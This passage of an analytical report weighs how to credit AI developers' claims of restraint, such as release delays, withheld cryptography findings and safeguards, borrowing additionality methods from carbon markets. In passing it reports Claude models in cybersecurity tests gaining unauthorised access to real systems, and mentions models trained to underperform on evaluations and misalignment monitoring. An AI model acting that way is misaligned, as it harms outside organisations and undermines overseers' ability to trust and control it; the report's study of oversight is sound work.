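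The Commission could reduce the advantage for dirty mills by resetting the default to the average emissions of the mills that remain unverified. Suppose three mills emit 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 tonnes, and verification is cheap. At a default of 2.2, the two cleaner mills get verified. If the Commission then bases the default on the remaining mill, it rises to 3.3 tonnes, and that mill also does better by proving its actual emissions. Steel mills can prove what they emit, but in the earlier example of ten carbon projects, the projects that needed the money had no way to prove it, so resetting the rate drove them out.

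## How claims of AI restraint are made and judged today

AI developers publish statements about their own restraint. Researchers and advocacy groups grade some of these statements, and a few outside evaluators now see internal evidence. Most of these reviewers ask whether a company did what it promised, but they rarely ask whether it would have done the same anyway. Nobody can adjust a developer's account the way Kyoto reviewers adjusted Slovakia's inventory.

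AI developers' claims of restraint usually concern a release, a finding, the pace of development or a safeguard. In each case, restraint may also have been good business, the developer may have lacked the capability or computing power to do more, or a government may have left the developer little choice.

### Releases that a government limited

OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models on June 26, 2026, in a preview planned for 20 partners. It said the US government had asked for the limit: "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview for a small group" (Fortune, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". The broad release followed on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

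If OpenAI would otherwise have released the models to everyone on June 26, the delay was 13 days. The cause, a request from the US government, is unusually well documented. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* (2026), a person familiar with OpenAI's thinking said the company was not happy about it.

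OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. But The Information reports that Altman also told staff it was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, which makes it sound like a sensible business decision. A small launch also takes less computing power. Gillenwater's advice to name the intervention helps here, because the 13 days are probably additional if the intervention is the government's request, but probably not if it is OpenAI's own concern for safety.

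OpenAI had also just seen how the government could treat a company it considered a risk. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic disputed the order but had to take the models offline, according to Fortune. One of them was Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. An October 2026 analysis in *Lawfare* dates their return to July 1. A reviewer who only counted the days offline would credit Anthropic with 19 days of restraint, even though it had opposed the order.

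Carbon reviewers often start by checking whether the law already required a project. Outsiders can't easily check this for AI releases in the United States. An executive order in June called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it, and calls it voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the order as involuntary licensing in practice. While the terms remain secret, a developer can claim that it chose a delay the government demanded.

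Anthropic has a better claim to restraint for its earlier decision, in April, to share its Mythos model with selected partners instead of opening it to the public. This was two months before the executive order and the export controls, so it seems less likely that the government forced the decision. Limited computing power or the commercial appeal of an exclusive launch could still explain some of the delay, and outsiders don't know when Anthropic would otherwise have released the model.

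### Findings kept back

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement says they are not publishing their "methods or exact discovery timelines".

The companies don't seem to be hiding a lack of capability. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. This is a useful precedent for having a trusted reviewer confirm that a withheld finding exists without making it public.

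It is harder to tell how much the companies gave up. They consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, so the government may have made part of the decision. They are also moving their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Publishing an attack before then might endanger their own systems along with everyone else's.

Security researchers commonly give defenders time to fix a flaw before publishing it. A common-practice test like the one Michaelowa recommends for carbon projects would therefore probably treat the companies' decision to withhold the methods as normal conduct. That decision can be right even if it is not additional, meaning that the companies would have made it anyway.

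Sometimes the claimed motive and the commercial one lead to the same decision. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping such information secret might slow a dangerous race, but it also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors.

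### Slower training, faster research

OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing reinforcement learning, a training stage in which models learn from rewards, to improve safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, connects these reports to a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. In four of Anthropic's cases, Claude models meant to be working in a simulation gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

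A company that cared only about profit might still slow training after such incidents, because it has to find the fault and customers and investors would worry if it didn't. It could also use the computing power it saves for other research, so its overall progress might hardly slow.

METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The claim about training could still be true, because Anthropic could have slowed one kind of training and still be moving faster overall, though not as fast as it would have otherwise. Similarly, the brickworks could make its first kiln cleaner but emit more in total after building a second.

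To measure how much Anthropic has slowed down, a reviewer would need to know how fast it would have gone otherwise, and even its actual speed is uncertain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic published in August with the private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

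The speed of progress also affects how much a company gives up by delaying. If it now makes progress twice as fast as it did a year ago, it gives up as much progress in a three-month pause as it would have in a six-month pause then.

Cotra worries that people are discussing how to verify pledges to slow down before companies make verifiable claims. Companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. To check a claim of slower training, a reviewer would need at least the original schedule, the actual schedule and the reasons for each change.

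### Cost as evidence of restraint

In October 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, who had listed actions that seemed inconsistent with the company's stated concern about safety. These included deals for $500 billion of computing power and a new version of Anthropic's safety policy, which dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied that the computing deals were ordinary business and that the policy needed flexibility. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China and supporting export controls.

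*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Amodei wrote, "We have very strong biological safeguards on our models." He said that trials of how much the models could help with biological work had produced worrying results, and that the company had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for weapons. If that is right, the safeguards block some things the models could otherwise do.

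How much a company loses by a decision is useful evidence of additionality, much as a carbon project's return without credits is, because a company is less likely to have done something for profit if it lost money by doing it. But any benefits have to be subtracted from the losses. Export controls, for example, may lose Anthropic some goodwill and sales, but they also hold back its Chinese competitors. Strict filters turn away some legitimate customers, but they also protect the company from the scandal of a biological attack planned with its product.

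Mowshowitz, a writer who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees that the decisions on Amodei's list required substantial sacrifices. He also thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the company to decide as it did, including in ways not obvious to the public. Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision.

OpenAI's safeguards raise similar questions. In September it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that it would initially limit the most powerful of those capabilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. They had to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast, and governments that their models were not too dangerous. Visible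 safeguards help reassure governments, and perhaps investors too. A company also has a strong reason to add safeguards before a release if a government can delay it.

Evaluators can measure the effect of safeguards, unlike that of delays and withheld findings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that cybersecurity evaluations normally run models without the safeguards that come with released versions. By comparing the same model with and without a filter, evaluators can estimate how many harmful requests the filter stops. They still can't tell whether the company would have installed the filter anyway for commercial reasons.

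States also claim restraint. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted that policy in 2022, and there was no public sign that China planned to hand such decisions to a machine. The statement may make a later change of policy more embarrassing for either government, but neither had to give up anything it was known to be planning.

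### Scorecards of what companies promised

The best-known reviews of AI commitments compare companies' conduct or documents with a list of promises or good practices.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and to protect their "weights", the files that contain a trained model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

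At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. METR has tracked which companies published a framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the contents.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a reporting scheme for the Hiroshima Process, under which the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023.

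| Scheme | Who judges | Evidence | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Wang and colleagues | Companies' public disclosures | 0 to 100% on a fixed rubric | Average just over 50%; OpenAI highest at 83% |
| Seoul commitments, publication | METR | Published frameworks | Published or not | 12 of 20 companies by late 2025 |
| Seoul commitments, quality | Stelling and colleagues | Text of 12 frameworks | 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria | 8% to 35% |
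| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | A panel of independent experts | Public information and a survey of companies | Grades from A to F | C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, D or D− for five others |
| Hiroshima Process reports | Nobody; the OECD publishes the answers | Companies' answers to a questionnaire | None | About 20 organisations in the first round |

None of these schemes compares what a company did with what it would have done without its commitment. A company that would have tested its models anyway gets the same score as one that started testing because it had promised to. That is reasonable if the aim is to encourage good practice, since the public benefits from the tests either way. But a rival deciding whether to slow down in return needs to know whether the other company gave anything up.

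The White House scores have little to do with restraint, because none of the eight commitments is a promise to delay or abandon a model. The Seoul promise is much closer to one. But a company whose models never approach its thresholds can keep that promise without giving anything up. Each company sets its own thresholds, so one that sets them high will rarely have to stop.

The scores also depend heavily on disclosure. The average score for protecting model weights in the White House study was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security but not described it publicly, sometimes for sound reasons. Nine of Slovakia's adjustments for transport emissions disappeared once it explained its model. Similarly, a company can raise a low score just by publishing more, without changing its security.

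Expert panels can consider more than a fixed rubric does, but their grades are harder to reproduce. In the December 2025 index, no company, including the two with the highest overall grades, got above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Those grades reflect what the panel considers adequate for the danger, not how far a company has departed from its commercial interest, so a company could make large sacrifices and still get a D.

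The Hiroshima reports are the least demanding because companies describe their own practices and nobody scores the answers. They still give later reviewers something to check, since a company that describes its release process one year will find it harder to misdescribe it the next.

### Low risk, and the reason for it

METR came closer to examining causes in a review published on October 20, 2026. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems acting on goals their developers did not intend) was low as of July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons: the company's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both hidden and pervasive, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

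Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, but attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

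A developer can truthfully report a low risk of catastrophe while having done little to bring it about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 30% chance that it would try if it could, and a 50% chance that it would get past the safeguards. If these chances multiply, the overall risk is 0.15%. The safeguards only halve the risk, which would be 0.3% without them. The risk is low mainly because the model is probably not capable of causing a catastrophe. If the model were certainly capable, the risk would be 15%, so in this example the risk will rise quickly as the developer's models improve.

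This resembles the steelworks that closed because nobody wanted its steel. Limited capability could still be a form of restraint if a company had chosen not to build a stronger model, but that seems unlikely to explain much here, given how fast Anthropic's research was moving.

METR had reached a similar judgement in May about a different danger, that AI would automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research in important fields. Anthropic's report had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that report.

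In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's newer account of the same danger in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again accepted that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Scoring these reviews only by their final verdicts would count them as endorsements and leave out METR's doubts about Anthropic's reasons.

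### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions before publication.

Anthropic announced different terms on October 15, though they did not apply to that review. Akinai (2026) reports for a Japanese news site that six METR staff now have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They also have company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic can't veto their risk analyses but can require narrow redactions.

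The first results were the November review and the assessment of research speed. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence is hidden, but they can't check it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it more important for other experts to see it.

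Closer access seems to have reduced the evidence that was published. The October review had no redactions, while the assessment based on much fuller access had most of its best evidence redacted. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Evaluators who see more of a company's secrets will have more that they can't publish, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open the company has been.

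Outside review can also improve a company's own records. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. While collecting material for METR, it came across transcripts the search had missed that contained a fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic then broadened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. Kyoto reviews had a similar effect when governments corrected their inventories before reviewers could adjust them.

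Embedded evaluators might also be able to see launch plans that a company wrote before it announced a delay. Such plans would be better evidence of what the company would otherwise have done than anything it wrote afterwards, although a company that expected evaluators to read its plans could make them more ambitious than it intended. METR's reviews in October and November examined how dangerous Anthropic's models were and how fast its research was moving, but did not test claims of restraint in this way.

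## What explicit discounts could do for AI restraint

Suppose a developer promises to wait at least 90 days between finishing a model's safety tests and releasing it. A reviewer needs only those two dates to check whether it did. But to decide how much credit the developer deserves for holding back, the reviewer must also estimate when it would have released the model if safety had not been a concern. A discount for doubtful additionality could help only with that estimate.

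### Promises that records can settle

Pass-fail judgement suits promises about observable acts. Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments by breaking them into narrower yes-or-no questions, each taken word for word from the text. A company got a point if public documents showed that it had done what the question described. But how much a pass means depends on the wording. One question is whether the company advances AI safety research, and a company could pass that one with very little work.

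Conditional promises can also be judged this way. A 2026 report from IFP, an American think tank, describes "pacing" as an if-then rule. If automated AI research crosses a threshold for severe risk, policy would push companies to move resources into spreading existing AI or making further automation safer. Reviewers could check whether the resources moved without asking what the companies would otherwise have done.

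Some partial scores don't involve a counterfactual. A developer that promised to wait 90 days and waited 81 has delivered 90% of its promise, whatever its reasons. A reviewer working from poor records might be only 90% sure that a developer waited at all. Neither figure measures how much the promise changed the developer's behavior.

### Graded judgement in published proposals

Most proposals for AI agreements are about compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, defines verifiability as how far states can determine whether others are complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations.

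*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to proposing a discount. It notes that a verifier might conclude only that a state is 90% likely to be compliant. If the evidence is ambiguous, the verifier could ask for clarification, investigate further or, in extreme cases, demand a pause. The parties could also apply a penalty "in part or with some probability", so that a state cannot avoid punishment for one large violation by splitting it into many doubtful ones.

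Suppose inspectors find ten suspicious incidents, each 40% likely to be a violation. A rule that punishes only incidents more likely than not to be violations would impose no penalty, although on average four of the ten are real violations. Applying 40% of the penalty to each incident would add up to four full penalties. This is the same averaging argument as for the 100 brickworks, but here it is used to scale penalties for suspected breaches, not to give credit for restraint.

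Baker and colleagues also describe something like a conservativeness factor. A verifier could use a data centre's electricity use to estimate how much computing it did, then check whether the developer's declared work accounts for all of it. To stop a developer hiding work by running its chips more efficiently than expected, the verifier would assume high efficiency. If it assumed 50% and an honest developer managed only 40%, a fifth of the estimated computing would seem to be missing. The researchers suggest assuming an efficiency that developers can achieve in practice, and helping them reach it. Like the forest deductions, this factor deals with doubt about a quantity and doesn't address motives.

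Outside researchers have graded climate pledges too. In *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk*, Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues rated the credibility of countries' net-zero targets. They considered whether a target is legally binding, whether a credible plan supports it, and whether current policies are already lowering emissions, according to Axios' *The climate confidence gap* (2023). About 90% of the 35 targets fell into the lower two of three confidence groups. When the researchers counted only the high-confidence targets on top of existing policies, they projected 2.4°C of warming by 2100, according to AFP (2023). That calculation counts each pledge in full or not at all, based on confidence that countries will deliver. It doesn't estimate whether they would have cut emissions anyway.

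Some writers want an AI version of the Paris Agreement. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026), Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, proposes pairing evolving commitments with ways to assess their credibility and impact, but she does not describe a scoring method. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* warns that states can set themselves weak goals under such a system and face only political pressure.

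None of these proposals would discount a party's claimed restraint, so the procedure below is this report's own analysis of how reviewers might do it, using methods from carbon markets and emissions reviews.

### From six months to two

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a model ready and plans to release it on 1 January. It releases the model on 1 July instead and reports six months of restraint.

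The reviewers first choose a unit, the simplest being months of delay to the public release. They then subtract any delay the law required. A mandatory government review took up January and February, which leaves four months. If the government also claims credit from an international body, those two months count toward its claim, because the law was its decision. Counting them for both parties would credit the same delay twice.

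The reviewers then estimate how much of the remaining delay had other causes. The developer was short of the chips it needed to serve customers, and they put half of the four months down to that:

credited restraint = (reported delay − required delay) × credited share

With a credited share of 0.5, the result is (6 − 2) × 0.5, or two months. If the evidence supports any share from 0.3 to 0.7, the reviewers should publish a range of 1.2 to 2.8 months along with the central figure.

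They should also explain what the half means. If the shortage would have held up the release until 1 May anyway, the developer added exactly two months. But if there is an even chance that the shortage alone would have delayed the release until July, the developer added either zero or four months. Two months is then only an average, like the 60 credits for a brickworks, and a range of 1.2 to 2.8 would be misleading because it includes neither possible value.

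Because causes can overlap, reconstructing the calendar is safer than subtracting each cause separately. If the government review and the chip shortage both lasted only through January and February, all four remaining months were voluntary. A reviewer who subtracted two months for each would deduct the same period twice.

The developer should be able to reply and then appeal to a separate body, as governments could under Kyoto. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that auditors let companies correct factual errors without letting them unduly influence the conclusions. Suppose the developer produces delivery records showing that it had enough chips by 1 April, and so could have released the model three months earlier than it did. Its credit should then rise from two months to three. That is above the published range, which was based on judgement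 rather than a statistical method with a known error rate.

### A pledge of three months

Suppose the developer had promised a rival at least three months of voluntary delay. Even the top of the range falls short before the appeal, so the developer has broken its promise, but after the appeal it has barely kept it. The discount has brought back a pass-fail test, and both companies have reason to argue over whether the credited share is 0.7 or 0.75.

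A promise to wait three months after the model was ready would have been much easier to judge. The developer waited six months, so it would pass even if only two of those months were voluntary. This wording seems better for an agreement that needs a firm verdict, as long as everyone understands that passing doesn't show how much the developer gave up.

The rivals could avoid the threshold by matching each other's credited delay month for month. An error of a tenth of a month would then change the response by about three days rather than end the agreement. But a cautious rival might match only the lower end of the range. Although that margin of safety makes sense for a single claim, repeating it can gradually undo a reciprocal agreement. If each side credits the other with 60% of the central estimate and one side holds back for two months, the other responds with 1.2 months, the first then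 responds with about 0.7, and so on.

### What a month is worth

Even a correct number of months may be a poor measure of danger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its illustrative numbers, the period takes 18 months at full speed, and half of the gain in capability comes in the last three. Each of those three months therefore adds, on average, about five times as much capability as an earlier month.

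A developer can also make up some of the time lost to a pause, because its computing power keeps growing while it is paused. Gan's equations imply that a six-month pause would postpone the end of the period by only about 2.4 months if it came at the start, and by about 5.2 months if it came after month 15.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that slowing down late is worth more than slowing down early, because the risk is higher by then and AI systems are better at helping with safety research. It suggests tracking progress with a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Reviewers could credit developers for the points of capability they gave up instead of the months they delayed. But reviewers would have to test unreleased models and watch for developers that train models to do badly on the tests.

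Computing power is easier to audit. One of the project's proposals would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, with auditors inside the companies checking the split. But the amount of computing a developer gives up can overstate how much progress it gives up. In Gan's model, a developer that cuts its research computing by three-quarters still advances half as fast at a given level of capability. Delaying a release may not slow research at all if the developer keeps using the model internally.

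Reviewers could keep separate accounts for release delays, research computing and safeguards. They then wouldn't have to invent a way to convert one into another, but they couldn't always say which of two developers had held back more. This may not matter much to a rival deciding how to respond to a particular delay.

### Too few claims to average

British nuclear workers can already receive compensation based on the probability that radiation caused their cancer. Courts use an all-or-nothing test with a threshold of 50%. Under a scheme that an employer and its unions set up in 1982, a worker qualifies at 20%, and a higher probability usually brings a higher payment (Central Trade Union Committee, 2026).

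The United States uses a formula for the same problem, which CDC's *Calculating Probability of Causation (PC)* sets out:

probability of causation = risk from radiation ÷ (ordinary risk + risk from radiation)

If a worker's ordinary risk of a cancer was 8% and radiation added two percentage points, the probability that radiation caused the worker's cancer is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. The calculation relies on cancer rates in large populations, and nobody has comparable rates for AI developers that say they delayed a model for safety.

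There are also too few developers for errors to average out reliably. Suppose every claim has an independent 50% chance of being fully additional, and reviewers give each claim half credit. With 100 claims, the total will usually be within about 10% of the truth. With four, it will be exactly right only three times in eight, and one time in eight either all four claims will be fully additional or none will. The wind farm simulation had 10,000 farms, so it is weak evidence that errors would average out across a few developers.

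Reviewers could compare planned and actual dates for launches that nobody described as restrained, much like comparing a protected forest with similar land elsewhere. If such launches typically slip by a month, a month of any claimed delay is probably ordinary slippage. The ranges should stay wide, because there would be few launches to compare and the companies change quickly.

### Inflated and secret records

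A developer that expects a credited share of 0.5 could report a longer delay, much as carbon projects can inflate their claims. In the invented case, it might claim a planned release date of the previous July, six months before the real one. Reviewers could accept only schedules they received before the delay began, and check them against records that are hard to fake, such as orders for computing capacity or forecasts given to investors.

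Employees could also help. Baker and colleagues suggest putting a company's account of its computing use on a supervised computer, where staff could check the parts they know about. The verifier would not see the private records, and the company would not see the employee's screen. Loyal staff could still lie. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They don't consider the top two levels technically or organisationally feasible yet. A discount can't solve this problem, because reviewers who don't know that a schedule is false can't tell how much of the claimed effort to discount.

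The need for secrecy also limits what reviewers can publish, because competitors could infer from a range of months when a model was ready. For compliance tests, Baker and colleagues note that reporting only yes or no leaks the least information. Brundage and colleagues would give full audit reports to company boards and sometimes to regulators, and publish a summary or redacted version. Reviewers of restraint could likewise publish a rounded range and keep the exact dates private.

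If a developer refuses to show its records, assessors could apply an unfavourable default, such as giving no credit. This would encourage disclosure, but it would be unfair to a company that withholds a dangerous finding for good reason. In that case, a trusted government agency could examine the evidence, as Britain's cybersecurity agency did with the weaknesses in cryptography.

### Who sets the share

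Assessors may honestly disagree about what share of a delay to credit. The AI Futures Project proposes combining several outside assessors' estimates of a company's risk in a weighted average, with the same weights for every company. Credited shares could be combined in the same way. If three assessors credit 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 of a hypothetical four-month delay, the simple average is 0.5 and the company gets two months of credit. If the company persuades the most generous assessor to choose 1.0, the average rises to 0.6 and the credit to 2.4 months. The median would stay at 0.5, so it offers some protection against pressure on a single assessor.

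The project concedes that companies will press assessors to find their systems safe, and that it is hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure. It adds that a government could misuse subjective assessments to punish a company it dislikes. Both problems would apply to judgements about restraint. Publishing each assessor's estimate and reasons would make manipulation easier to spot, though secrecy limits how much assessors could publish.

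A formula can be useful even if its terms were bargained over. The British unions negotiated "generosity factors" that favour workers, and employers accepted the compensation scheme partly because both sides wanted to avoid long and expensive court cases. The United States and China face no comparable court. With only two leading powers, each could also work out in advance which formula would favour it, so agreeing on a method early wouldn't remove the politics. If either government can reject the result, an international discount would be useful mainly for persuasion.

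### Restraint that cannot offset a breach

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, so a cut in one place can in principle make up for emissions in another. Restraint in AI often doesn't work this way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing AI that far exceeds human abilities. If one developer built such a system anyway, restraint by ten others would not make up for it.

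For this reason, developers should not be able to use credited months as permits, for example to skip a safety test or exceed a capability limit. The credit could still inform a rival's decision to reciprocate or the public's opinion of a company, and it would then resemble a contribution claim.

Real restraint by one side can backfire. In Gan's analysis, if a rival country keeps racing, some rules that lower the leading country's own risk of catastrophe raise the risk for the world, because the rival can catch up when AI is already very capable. If both countries pause, each still needs time to respond if the other cheats. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of a pause but only 5.7 months after two years, because its computing power keeps growing. Cooperation remains sustainable for about 19 months, or nearly 32 if monitoring costs half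 as much. Even a perfectly accurate discount would not show whether a pause was approaching that limit.

### Quality of evidence or probability of cause

Reviewers could base a discount on how good the evidence is instead of on what probably caused the restraint. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains the difference with an analogy to weather forecasting, where the probability in a forecast is separate from how far to trust the process that produced it.

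Suppose two developers report the same delay, and reviewers' best estimate is that half of each delay was voluntary. One developer has handed over dated plans and chip delivery records, while the other has only issued a press statement. A discount based only on the probable cause would give both the same credit. A discount based on the strength of the evidence might give 100% credit for records that auditors have verified, 50% for unverified company documents and 10% for a press statement. The levels described by Brundage and colleagues could serve as a starting point for this scale.

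This scale would be easier to agree on, because reviewers can see what evidence they have, and it would reward disclosure. But it could give full credit for a well-documented delay even if a chip shortage caused the entire delay.

The two discounts work better together. The reviewers could use the probable causes to set the central estimate and the quality of the evidence to set the width of the range. An estimate of two months might have a range of 1.6 to 2.4 with good records, but zero to four with only a press statement. If the reviewers credited the lower end, the developer with good records would get 1.6 months and the one with only a press statement would get nothing. Developers would have a reason to open their records, but records that pointed to a chip shortage would lower the estimate.

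| Claim | Suitable judgement | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "We waited the 90 days we promised" | Pass-fail | Two dates settle it |
| "We stayed below the agreed capability limit" | Pass-fail | Restraint elsewhere cannot make up for a breach |
| "Our safeguard blocks most harmful requests" | Discount for weak evidence | Tests with and without the safeguard can measure its effect |
| "We moved computing from research to customers" | Discount for weak evidence on the amount, and for probable cause on the motive | Auditors can check the amount, but high demand might explain the move |
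| "We delayed the release for safety" | Discount for probable cause, with a range | Plans and deliveries can help to separate the causes |
| "We withheld a dangerous finding" | Confirmation by a trusted reviewer | There is no natural quantity to multiply |

For some claims, reviewers should publish no number. A developer that says only "we could have moved faster" has given no date, amount of computing or level of capability to compare with what it actually did. Giving it 10% credit for weak evidence would be meaningless, because there is no claimed amount to take 10% of.
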